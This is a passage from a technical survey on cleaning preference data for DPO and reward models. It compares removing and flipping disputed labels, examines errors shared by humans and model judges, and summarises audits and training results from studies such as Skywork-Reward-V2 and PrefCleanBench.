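- All 1,000 pairs after flipping the disputed ones, with 30% wrong labels, are worth 160.

By this measure, removal helps only if the judge is right more than 62.5% of the time. A judge that is right 60% of the time would still raise label accuracy to 81.8%, but the 550 remaining pairs would be equivalent to only about 223 clean ones. The formula comes from a theoretical bound for simplified policies, so it is a guide to the trade-off but does not predict the result of a particular training run.

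The corrected version of DPO is also an alternative to filtering, because it uses every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues tested it on film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. It reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88. However, it was designed for random flips at a known rate, and real labelling mistakes are less regular.

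### When flipping helps

If the developer flips the labels on the disputed pairs instead of removing the pairs, a flipped label is correct only where the judge was right and the person was wrong. In the example, that is 175 of 400 pairs, or 43.75%, so most of the flips replace a correct label with a wrong one.

A flipped label is right more often than not only if a is greater than h. On every disputed pair, either the grader or the original label is right, but not both. On all other pairs, both are right or both are wrong. Whichever is more accurate overall must therefore be more accurate on the disputed pairs, even if their errors are not independent.

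Flipping the human label on every disputed pair leaves the developer with the judge's labels throughout, since the judge and the human labels already agree on the other pairs. In the example, this lowers accuracy from 75% to 70%. If the judge were more accurate than the human labels, flipping would help, but the developer could get the same dataset from the judge alone, without paying for human labels.

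Flipping makes more sense when it is limited to pairs the judge is more likely to get right. A judge that is right 70% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time when its scores differ by three points or more. If 75% of the human labels for those pairs are right, flipping the ones the judge disagrees with raises label accuracy to 90%.

A developer can't decide whether to flip labels from the agreement rate alone. If the judge were right 75% of the time and the people 70%, they would still agree on 60% of pairs, but 56.25% of the flipped labels would now be right. *When Annotators Disagree*, by Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, shows how to estimate label noise from agreement between annotators. With one human label and one judge, such an estimate also needs either an assumption about which is more accurate or a sample of labels that the developer trusts.

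The same condition may help explain mixed results in practice. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) obtained higher average rewards from removing pairs than from flipping them with a GPT-4o judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gained from flipping pairs rejected by a process built on carefully verified human labels.

### Errors that people and the judge share

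Independence is the least realistic assumption. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that fake references and rich formatting sway both people and model judges. It also cites evidence that model judges favour longer answers more than people do, so length can mislead both, but to different degrees.

Suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 pairs, the worse response is longer and its length misleads both the person and the judge. Error rates on the other 900 pairs are unchanged. Before filtering, 67.5% of the human labels are right. The filter keeps all 100 of the misleading pairs and 60% of the others, for a total of 640. Only 73.8% of those labels are right.

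Filtering also makes the data more biased towards length, because the 100 shared errors grow from 10% of the pairs to 15.6%. Agreement rises from 60% to 64%, even though both the people and the judge have become less accurate. A developer who knew their separate accuracies (67.5% and 63%) and assumed their errors were independent would expect them to agree on about 55% of pairs, and would expect 78% of the kept labels to be right.

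Adding judges can make this worse. In the table below, every judge is misled on the same 100 pairs. On the remaining pairs, each judge is right 70% of the time, independently of the other judges. The filter keeps a pair only if all the judges agree with the human label.

| Judges | Kept, no shared errors | Right, no shared errors | Kept, 10% shared errors | Right, 10% shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
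| None | 100% | 75.0% | 100% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 87.5% | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 39.0% | 94.2% | 45.1% | 73.3% |
| 3 | 26.4% | 97.4% | 33.8% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 98.9% | 26.4% | 61.4% |

Each extra judge deletes more of the correct labels but none of the shared errors. With four judges, the kept labels are less accurate than the unfiltered ones. The cautious rule, which deletes a pair only if two judges both dispute it, does better here. It keeps 82.9% of the data, and 74.1% of those labels are right.

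Real judges do share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for equally accurate but independent judges. Differences in difficulty among the sentence pairs explained only 6.8% of the overall gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges.

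Choosing judges from different companies does not reliably solve this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on response pairs with known labels. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Both studies measured errors that models share with each other. A judge could share fewer or more errors with people.

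Ordinary human labels can't reveal the errors that people and a judge share. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated a test for whether a model can replace a human annotator. Models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 100% of the time if they shared the people's bias, but only 91% of the time if they did not, because avoiding the people's mistake lowered a model's agreement with them. *JABER* (2026) therefore treats agreement as having two possible explanations, a correct label or a shared bias, and updates its estimate of each as new judgments arrive. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking for shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. For a length bias, these labels would have to come from people who had taken the time to look past the length.

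### Passing by luck

A judge that guesses will match the human label on half of all pairs. Three responses can be ordered in six ways and four in 24, so a guessing judge passes a strict filter on a ranking of four once in 24 attempts on average.

Luck matters most when a developer filters written verdicts, because the developer can call the judge again if a verdict fails the filter. With four attempts at a pair, a guessing judge produces at least one matching verdict 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). With eight attempts, the number Ye and colleagues used for Con-J, it does so 99.6% of the time. Even for a ranking of four items, four attempts raise the chance of a match from 4% to 16%.

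Suppose a judge can tell which response people preferred in 400 of 1,000 pairs and guesses on the other 600. On a single attempt, it matches people on 700 pairs, and 300 of those matches (43%) are lucky guesses. If the developer allows up to four attempts per pair and keeps the first match, about 962 pairs pass and 58% of the matches are lucky guesses. The next judge learns to imitate the rationales that justify these guesses.

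Requiring all four attempts to match reverses the effect. A judge that guesses then passes only one time in 16, so about 438 pairs remain, and fewer than 9% of them passed by luck. This works only if the attempts vary, because a judge that guesses once and repeats its answer would pass half the time.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman made a similar calculation for human labellers in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*. In their model, people always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. If two people label 1,000 items and agree on 900, the 100 disagreements suggest that about 100 of the agreements were also coin flips that happened to match. The upper limit on such matches is 13.8% of the agreed items, with 95% confidence. With five labellers who all agreed on 660 of 1,000 items, the limit would be only 5%, because five coin flips rarely match. This advantage depends on the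 flips being independent, which errors from the shared length bias above are not.

### The tilt towards easy pairs

The calculation so far treats all pairs as equally difficult apart from the shared errors. Suppose instead that half the pairs are easy and half are hard. On the easy ones, people are always right and the judge is right 90% of the time. On the hard ones, both guess. Overall accuracy is still 75% for people and 70% for the judge.

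The filter now keeps 450 of the 500 easy pairs and 250 of the 500 hard ones. Easy pairs grow from 50% of the data to 64%, and label accuracy rises from 75% to 82.1%. The whole improvement comes from this shift, because the labels on easy pairs were already all correct and the labels on hard pairs are still right only half the time.

Real judges show a similar pattern. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports that people disagreed more often about answers on which two judges disagreed. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, reports that people agreed with each other more on the pairs kept by a filter that required a panel of judges to be unanimous than on the pairs it discarded.

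Filtering can also hide real differences in taste. Suppose raters preferred the shorter response in 70 of 100 similar pairs and the longer one in the other 30. If the judge always picks the shorter response, the filter deletes all 30 minority labels, and every remaining label favors the shorter response. With the original labels, the DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when the policy's implied probability of preferring the shorter response is 70%. After filtering, the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%, so training pushes the policy further towards short responses than the raters' preferences justify.

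There is still a reasonable case for removing hard pairs. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, showed that unreliable labels concentrated in hard cases can make some simple classifiers misclassify easy ones, even when the dataset is large. Random mistakes spread over all the data do less harm. They suggest leaving hard cases out of training, and estimate that adding a second annotator would expose about half of them. Their proofs concern worst-case arrangements of the data and don't show how often a language model would have the same problem.

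Brodley and Friedl warn that an unusual but correct label can look like a mistake. If people prefer a blunt one-line answer to a particular question and the judge usually favours fuller ones, the filter deletes an example that the policy could have learned from. The filter most often discards close comparisons, which are also the ones a well-trained policy most needs to learn. Brodley and Friedl describe an older method in which a human expert reviews suspicious examples and decides whether each is an error or an exception. In the original example, the expert would review 400 pairs to find 175 wrong labels, and would still miss the 75 wrong labels on which the person and the judge agreed.

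## Human audits of what filters keep and discard

Developers can estimate how accurate their labels and their judge are by having people re-judge a sample of the data. If the sample includes both pairs the filter kept and pairs it discarded, they can also estimate how many wrong labels it missed and how many correct ones it removed.

### How Skywork cut 40 million pairs to 26 million

Liu and colleagues built the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models from 40 million preference pairs taken from more than 40 public sources. More than 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models.

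The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs, including every pair that originally had a human label. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain. Annotators then labelled some of the pairs. They could consult search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. That comes to roughly 100,000 "gold" labels, or one for every 400 pairs in the collection.

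The gold labels guided a loop that ran eight times:

1. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, they fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If the reward model got the gold pair wrong, they fetched eight. If it was right with probability p, they fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a pair it got right with 60% confidence brought in four and one with 95% confidence brought in one.
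3. Several language models labelled the fetched pairs by majority vote, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as worked examples.

The language models compared the two responses directly. Liu and colleagues considered pointwise scores impractical here because people and models would have had to use the same scoring standard.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. It used the best reward model from the loop and a "gold" reward model trained only on the human-verified labels. When the best reward model disagreed with a pair's label, language models judged the pair again, with gold examples in the prompt. A further check kept a pair only if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the best reward model or the language models.

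This left 26 million pairs, and Liu and colleagues trained the main reward models on those alone. For one experimental model, they also flipped pairs from the 14 million they had discarded and added them to the training data.

### What people thought of the kept and flipped pairs

Liu and colleagues drew random samples of kept and flipped pairs and asked people which response was better. They repeated the test with other filters, including two of their earlier reward models. The table shows how often people agreed with the label after filtering. For flipped pairs, this label is the reverse of the original.

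| Filter | Kept pairs | Flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reward model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier reward model (Gemma, 27 billion parameters) | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from the loop | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold reward models together | 86% | 92% |

The filter's quality matters most when it is used to flip labels. By a rough conversion from Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, 100 flipped pairs are worth about 71 clean ones if 92% of the new labels are right, but only about two if 57% are.

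The original labels must also have been poor. If the rates in the last row held for the 26 million kept pairs and the 14 million discarded, people would have agreed with only about 59% of the original labels. Flipping helps when the filter is more accurate than the labels, which is easier to achieve with labels this poor. The originally human-labelled pairs all went into the first stage, so the 92% is weak evidence for flipping labels that people gave.

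Liu and colleagues don't report how many pairs they sampled or how many people judged them. If each percentage came from 100 pairs, the 86% would have a margin of error of about seven points, and the two-point lead over the gold reward model alone could easily be chance. The gap between 57% and 92% would be convincing even with 50 pairs each.

The paper also doesn't identify the auditors. The gold reward model learned from a small group of annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper. If the same people did the audit, their agreement with the model partly measures how well it had learned their taste, an advantage the earlier reward models didn't have.

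In a separate comparison, language models with gold examples in the prompt matched the gold labels more often than people working without models did. The guided models matched the labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones, while the people matched them on 81% and 76%. Without human guidance, the models matched them on 75% and 63%.

The gold labels could still be wrong. To save time, the researchers had language models mark responses to objective questions as correct or incorrect before the annotators saw them. An annotator who accepted a wrong mark would have added the model's error to the gold labels, and an audit that followed the same procedure could miss it. The annotators also discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better, so the gold reward model was trained on few of the closest comparisons.

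The audit fits the results of training reward models on an early, smaller version of the data. After eight rounds, the reward model trained on the filtered pairs averaged 79.0 on a set of benchmarks, and adding flipped pairs raised this to 83.0. When Liu and colleagues filtered without human guidance, adding flipped pairs raised the average only from 74.2 to 74.5. They did not audit the flipped pairs from the unguided filtering, but a high share of wrong flips would explain the result.

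### Counting the good labels that a filter deletes

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) published the counts for a much smaller filter in *PADMÉ*. Their pairs are records of customer-service conversations, meant for testing judges rather than training a policy. A language model writes instructions for an agent to behave badly, adequately or well in one respect, such as friendliness. The label marks the conversation that came from the better instructions as the better one. It can be wrong, because an agent told to be clear may still confuse the customer.

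Two judge models, Nemotron Lightning 3.5 and then GPT-OSS-120B, compare the conversations in each pair, and the filter deletes the pair if either model's verdict differs from the label. To check the models, six annotators in two panels of three judged 150 unfiltered pairs without seeing the instructions or the models' verdicts. Each panel's majority vote decided whether a label was right.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
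|---|---|---|
| Kept by both judges | 88 | 16 |
| Deleted by Nemotron | 14 | 22 |
| Deleted by GPT-OSS | 8 | 2 |

Filtering raised label accuracy from 73.3% to 84.6%. It removed 24 of the 40 wrong labels, but also 22 of the 110 right ones. Nearly all of the benefit came from Nemotron. GPT-OSS deleted only ten pairs, eight of which were labelled correctly.

The counts also allow a check on the assumption that a judge's errors are independent of the label's. Nemotron accepted 87% of the right labels but rejected only 55% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts matched the panels on 79% of all pairs. If it had been that accurate on both right and wrong labels, 91% of the labels it kept would have been right, but only 84.2% were. Nemotron evidently tended to be wrong on the same pairs as the labels, although noise in the panels' votes could account for part of the gap. Only 51% of the votes were unanimous,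 and two annotators on the same panel agreed 68% of the time on average.

Flipping the labels on the 36 pairs that Nemotron disputed would have made 78.7% of all 150 labels correct. That is more accurate than leaving the labels alone, but less accurate than the labels that remained after deletion.

The filter kept only 26 of the 50 pairs about clear communication, compared with 42 of the 50 about friendliness. Label accuracy rose from 62% to 81% for clear communication and from 90% to 93% for friendliness. A developer who didn't replace the deleted pairs would therefore have less data about clarity, where the original labels were least accurate. Chang and colleagues generate new conversations for deleted pairs, up to twice, which restores much of the balance.

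The audit showed no sign that Nemotron removed the pairs people considered difficult, as annotators' confidence averaged 1.49 out of 2 both for the pairs it kept and for those it deleted. However, across the full dataset, the two judges kept 72% of the pairs that set good behaviour against bad, but only 53% of those that set adequate behaviour against bad. The filtered data therefore leans towards pairs with wide differences in intended quality. All six annotators worked at the authors' company, so their idea of good customer service may not be typical.

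### Who is right when a judge disputes a label

The same judge can be a useful filter for one dataset and a harmful one for another. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with JEV, a much cheaper model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no rationale, on 990 labelled items from three benchmarks. One of the researchers re-judged all 163 items on which either model contradicted the label, plus 20 controls, without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts.

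HaluEval tests whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. GPT-6's verdicts differed from 32 of the 240 labels in the sample, but after the human corrections it was wrong on only four answers. Both models' verdicts contradicted the label on 26 answers, and the reviewer found that the evidence did not support the label on 24 of them. Filtering this sample by agreement with GPT-6 would have removed mostly bad labels.

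JudgeBench tests correctness on hard questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic. JEV contradicted 75 of its 350 labels and was wrong in most of those cases, so a filter using JEV would have discarded mostly sound pairs. JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 pairs. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 of them, with JEV on one, and with neither on 11. On RewardBench, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 17 of 29 disagreements and with JEV on five.

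Re-judging only the disputed items reduces the work of an audit, and a developer could do the same before choosing between removing and flipping pairs. But this kind of audit can't measure the errors that the models share with the labels, and the verdicts here came from only one person.

### Agreement among judges instead of a human label

Some developers have no labels to check, so they create them from agreement among several judges. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* describes training data for a model that scores corrections of English sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 each chose the better of two corrections, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three made the same choice. The judges agreed on 4,846 of 8,093 pairs (59.9%), and the researchers used 2,400 of those for training.

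Labeling pairs by the unanimous choice of three model judges removes the cost of human labels and the carelessness of individual raters. It also removes the only check from outside the models, so a mistake that all three judges make becomes the label. Three judges choosing at random would still agree on a quarter of all pairs.

The researchers tested the judges on a separate dataset with human preferences. Individually, the judges were 75.5% to 80.5% accurate, and their unanimous verdicts were 83.1% accurate. Judges with the same individual accuracies but independent errors would have been right about 98% of the time when unanimous. Debatable human labels may explain some of this gap, but its size suggests that the judges share many errors. A majority vote was 79.0% accurate, slightly worse than Claude alone.

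Four annotators audited 50 pairs on which the judges had been unanimous and 50 on which they had split two to one. Annotators could answer "difficult" instead of choosing a correction, and the researchers counted a consensus when at least three of the four chose the same one.

| | Unanimous judges | Split judges |
|---|---|---|
| Human consensus matched the judges' label | 24 | 11 |
| Human consensus contradicted it | 7 | 8 |
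| No human consensus | 19 | 31 |

Where people reached a consensus, the judges' label matched it in 77.4% of the 31 unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the 19 split ones. With so few pairs, that difference could be chance. There is stronger evidence that people reached a consensus more often on unanimous pairs (p = 0.027). The audit therefore supports the claim that unanimity selects clearer pairs more strongly than the claim that it makes labels more accurate.

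People reached no consensus on 19 of the 50 pairs on which the judges were unanimous. This may be partly because the judges' prompt required them to choose a winner even when the corrections were nearly equal. If all three judges slightly preferred the same correction, their label was unanimous even though people might call the pair a tie.

The researchers also checked whether the judges favoured free rewrites over minimal corrections. On the 12 relevant pairs with a human consensus, people preferred the rewrite in ten and the judges in eight. This gives no sign of such a bias, but 12 pairs are too few to detect any but a very strong one.

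The researchers don't report training a model with the split pairs included, so the filter's effect on training is unknown. The number of wrong labels isn't enough to determine it, because the effect also depends on whether the errors are consistent or scattered.

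## Training runs on filtered and unfiltered preference data

Filtering a preference dataset also shrinks it and changes its mix of prompts, so a developer can't tell from an audit of the labels whether the filtered data will train a better policy. Yeh and Li tested this with PrefCleanBench, the benchmark they introduced in *Clean First, Align Later*. They cleaned four preference datasets with 13 methods, trained a policy on each cleaned version, and compared it with a policy trained on the original data.

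### How PrefCleanBench works

The labels come from different sources. For Anthropic-HH (160,800 training pairs), crowdworkers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies. Crowdworkers also labelled HelpSteer2 (8,677 pairs). People and language models together labelled PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996 pairs), a set of responses to harmful requests. The labels for UltraFeedback (54,825 pairs) come from GPT-4's scores, so a filter on this dataset checks one model's judgments against another's. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that those scores often conflict with an independent reward model's rankings.

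For the single-judge filter, GPT-4o reads both responses in one call, in random order, and scores each from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. It explains the scores afterwards, so the explanation can't influence them. A pair counts as disputed only if the rejected response scores higher, so ties stay in the data. One version of the filter removes disputed pairs and the other flips their preference labels.

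The committee consists of six public reward models that did well on RewardBench. A pair counts as disputed if at least four of them give the rejected response a higher reward than the chosen one.

Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. Cleaning affects both stages, so if a filter flips a correct label, the policy practises writing the worse response before DPO even begins. A reward model from outside the committee then scored each policy's responses to test prompts. These are the average rewards:

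| Dataset | No cleaning | One judge, removal | One judge, flipping | Committee, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.001 | 6.113 | 5.766 | 7.287 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.189 | 3.991 | 4.253 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 6.928 | 5.745 | 8.478 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.657 | 5.300 | 6.834 |

Removing the pairs that GPT-4o disputed lowered the reward on HelpSteer2 and raised it on the other three datasets, though by only about 0.1 on two of them. Flipping those pairs lowered the reward on all four. Using the committee to remove pairs gave the highest reward of all 13 methods on every dataset.

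Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. Under both, GPT-4o's flipping scored lower than no cleaning on all four datasets. Committee removal scored higher than no cleaning in seven of the eight comparisons, although one of the two reward models belongs to the same series as a committee member.

The results for flipping match the earlier calculation if GPT-4o was less accurate than the labels it disputed. Flipping can still help in some cases. When the committee flipped pairs instead of removing them, the reward rose from 6.001 to 7.010 on Anthropic-HH but fell on the other three datasets. Liu and colleagues also got better results by flipping labels, and people mostly agreed with the new labels.

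### How much the results vary by chance

A stricter committee rule, which removes a pair only if all six reward models disagree with its label, led to lower rewards than no cleaning on both PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. This is a reason for caution, because the majority rule also removes every one of those pairs but raised the reward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward was 6.318 without cleaning, 3.273 with the unanimous rule and 8.478 with the majority rule. The differences were smaller on HelpSteer2, where the corresponding rewards were 6.509, 5.211 and 6.834.

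Deleting the most clearly wrong labels halved the reward, and deleting more pairs then raised it far above the starting point. Large differences between training runs are a more likely explanation than the filtering, and Yeh and Li give no error bars. The single judge's gains of about 0.1 could therefore be chance. Its loss of 0.85 on HelpSteer2 could be too, because two unrelated filters lowered the score there by about as much when they removed 10% of the data but raised it slightly above the uncleaned policy's when they removed 20%.

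The committee result is better supported because Yeh and Li repeated it with other training methods and models. With seven alternatives to DPO, removing data with the committee raised the reward in 26 of 28 comparisons. One of the seven, the noise-corrected DPO of Chowdhury and colleagues, improved on all four datasets, so the filter still helped when the loss was already corrected for wrong labels.

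Committee removal raised the reward in 11 of 16 comparisons with four other base models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 7B. It raised the reward in all eight comparisons on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of the eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The results on the first two datasets are unlikely to be due to chance. Yeh and Li did not test the single judge with these other models, so the evidence for it still comes from one policy per dataset.

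### GPT-4o as both filter and grader

Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each policy trained on cleaned data with the policy trained on uncleaned data, using their responses to 200 test prompts. They report a win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which the policy trained on cleaned data won or tied.

| Dataset | One judge, removal | One judge, flipping | Committee, removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 49.0% | 57.0% | 70.5% |
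| UltraFeedback | 67.5% | 58.5% | 65.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73.0% | 62.5% | 77.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 47.0% | 51.5% | 75.0% |

By this measure, flipping did better than removal on two datasets, though each rate has a margin of error of about seven points because it is based on 200 prompts.

Because GPT-4o both cleaned the data and graded the policies, a policy trained on its choices could score well just by matching its preferences. There is little sign of this, since GPT-4o rated the policy trained on the committee's data higher on three of the four datasets. The average rewards could similarly favour the committee's policy, because reward models both filtered the data and scored the results. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgments with human judgments on 50 prompts from Anthropic-HH and found high agreement.

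A bigger problem is that the win-tie rate counts every tie in favour of the cleaned policy, so it would be above 50% even if the two policies were equally good. In a separate experiment, Yeh and Li tried two filters at four removal rates on each dataset, which produced 32 cleaned policies. The win-tie rate was above 50% for 30 of them, but only 15 had a higher average reward than the uncleaned policy.

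### Vague prompts and harmful pairs

To find out why removal beat flipping, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had disputed and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs mostly had clear instructions or specific questions. Many disputed pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without product data. Models tend to answer these with generic or invented text, so neither response is worth imitating. Flipping leaves such pairs in the dataset and also makes some correct labels wrong.

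If this explanation is right, part of the benefit comes from discarding bad prompts, and correcting the labels matters less. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports this explanation by showing that results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on the quality of the rejected ones. A filter that happens to remove pairs with weak chosen responses could help even if all their labels were right.

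Yeh and Li also read 100 Anthropic-HH pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed. The two responses were usually of similar quality, and sometimes both suggested harmful behaviour. They argue that a single judge has to pick one response and so keeps about half of these pairs, while the committee's votes are split, so it removes more of the pairs.

The committee's voting rule makes this doubtful. If six reward models voted at random, at least four would disagree with the label 34% of the time (22 of 64 outcomes). A single judge choosing at random would disagree with it 50% of the time and so remove more of these pairs than the committee. Ties may be a better explanation. GPT-4o can give two harmful responses the same low score, and its filter then keeps the pair. If it gave tied scores on more than about 31% of these pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would remove fewer than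 the randomly voting committee.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of having several judges, because the committee members are reward models and the single judge is a prompted language model. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of grader on responses to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. After DPO, the policy's length-corrected win rate was 23.9% with the small reward model PairRM ranking the pairs, 20.5% with the language model Mixtral 8x7B as judge, and 21.0% with the policy's own model as judge. Both language models are weak judges by current standards, but the result suggests that a single good reward model might have achieved some of the committee's gain.

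(The committee was not expensive. On Anthropic-HH, its six models needed less than six hours on four GPUs, while GPT-4o cost about $350.)

### Would random removal do as well?

PrefCleanBench has no control that removes pairs at random. It needs one because the methods remove different amounts of data, and Yeh and Li don't report how many pairs GPT-4o or the committee removed.

Some filters that ignore the preference labels still did well. One used a language model to tag each prompt with its topics and intentions, then kept the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, which is less than 4% of Anthropic-HH. Its rewards were 6.720 on Anthropic-HH, 4.001 on UltraFeedback, 7.034 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 6.518 on HelpSteer2, better than removal by GPT-4o on every dataset except UltraFeedback. The tags may select good prompts, or a random 6,000 might have done as well.

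Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, did include a random control. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on subsets of 2,000 pairs from three datasets, one of them TL;DR, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model measured the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. If the gap is negative, the reward model disputes the label. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies, which had these win rates:

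| Training pairs | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| 2,000 with the largest positive gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| 2,000 with gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| 2,000 with the largest negative gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| 2,000 chosen with two sources combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

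On TL;DR, the subset selected with the reward model did nearly 30 points better than the full dataset. The random subset did almost ten points better, so about a third of the gain came from using less data. On Anthropic-HH, the subset with the largest positive gaps did no better than the random one, and both did much worse than the full dataset. Deng and colleagues suspect that the reward model was unfamiliar with the preferences in that dataset.

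Training on the most strongly disputed pairs alone did harm on all three datasets, which is good evidence for removing them. But a typical filter also removes many pairs with only slightly negative gaps, which may be much less harmful. In a full dataset, correct labels would also offset some of the disputed pairs' influence.

The second source in the combined method is a small model that Deng and colleagues trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They compared how much this training had raised the probability of each response. They then converted each source's gap into a rough probability that the label is right, and combined the two:

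$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If the sources give 90% and 80%, the result is 97%. If they give 90% and 20%, the result is 69%, and the pair ranks far lower. The formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent. This is more plausible here than for two reward models of the same kind, because the two sets of gaps were only weakly correlated.

They repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B and 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs, a tenth of the dataset. When training started from the base version, the length-corrected win rate was 12.3% with random pairs, 16.6% with pairs chosen by the reward model, 19.3% with pairs chosen by the small DPO model, 19.5% with the combined method and 17.3% with the full dataset. The results were in the same order when training started from the Instruct version. Pairs chosen by either model alone worked better than random pairs, and the small DPO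 model's pairs beat the full dataset by almost as much as the combined method's did.

However, the combined method was more dependable, doing well on all three datasets. In the first experiment, pairs chosen by the small DPO model alone gave a win rate of only 30.8% on TL;DR, well below the rate for random pairs, and the reward model alone failed to beat random pairs on Anthropic-HH. This experiment is stronger evidence for using more than one grader than the committee result in PrefCleanBench, because it also tested the same graders alone.

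In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) simulated 400 chatbot users who each labelled 50 pairs of responses, with the two responses in each pair coming from different models. Some users labelled carefully and others often chose at random, with a reward model supplying the careful choices. Careful users choose the better model's response more often, so the filter uses that frequency to estimate how careful each user is and keeps the top 80%. An uninformative filter served as a random control.

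When the two responses being compared came from models of very different strength, filtering raised the trained policy's win rate over its starting point from 58% to 64%. When both responses came from the same model, the filter had no useful information and in effect removed users at random, and the win rate stayed at 59%. Selecting users by their true carefulness raised it to 67%, so identifying the right users mattered more than removing some of the data.

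*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection of preference pairs in online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses as it trains, and found that active selection did not reliably outperform random selection.

### Keeping pairs with a large score gap

A judge's scores also show how far apart it rates two responses. *COIG-P* (2025) uses this gap to filter pairs for a Chinese preference dataset built without human labels. Fifteen language models answered about 92,800 questions, and eight of them scored the answers. The researchers sampled pairs of answers to the same question, labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen, and kept the pair if the gap exceeded a threshold.

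To set the threshold, they built datasets with different minimum gaps from 1,000 questions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each. Scores on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, generally rose as the minimum gap increased to 2.0 points, then gradually fell. They used 2.0 for the full dataset of about one million pairs. Two postgraduate students checked 240 of these pairs and accepted 90.8%. To be accepted, a pair's chosen answer had to be correct and the better of the two.

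A small gap between two answers' scores is more likely to be a scoring error, so a moderate threshold should make the labels more accurate. The decline above 2.0 has at least two possible causes: a higher threshold leaves fewer pairs to train on, and the remaining pairs may be so lopsided that the policy learns little from them. Training on the same number of pairs at every threshold would have separated these two causes. GPT-4o both scored answers for the dataset and judged the benchmark, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with GPT-4o.

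*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found a similar limit in an experiment with 84 policies. For each prompt, the researchers sampled many responses from a model and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their rewards. The best pairs usually combined a response whose reward was two standard deviations above the mean with a response two standard deviations below it. These pairs did better than the usual choice of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Pairs with small gaps in reward did poorly, although no policy became worse than it had been before DPO.

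### Do hard pairs help or harm?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too hard for a model to learn from even when their labels are right. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on the other half. They repeated this three times, averaged the losses, and kept the pairs with the lowest loss.

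This is close to an agreement filter with the model as the judge. A DPO loss above 0.69 means training on the other half of the data raised the probability of the rejected response relative to the chosen one, so the model's ranking disagrees with the label.

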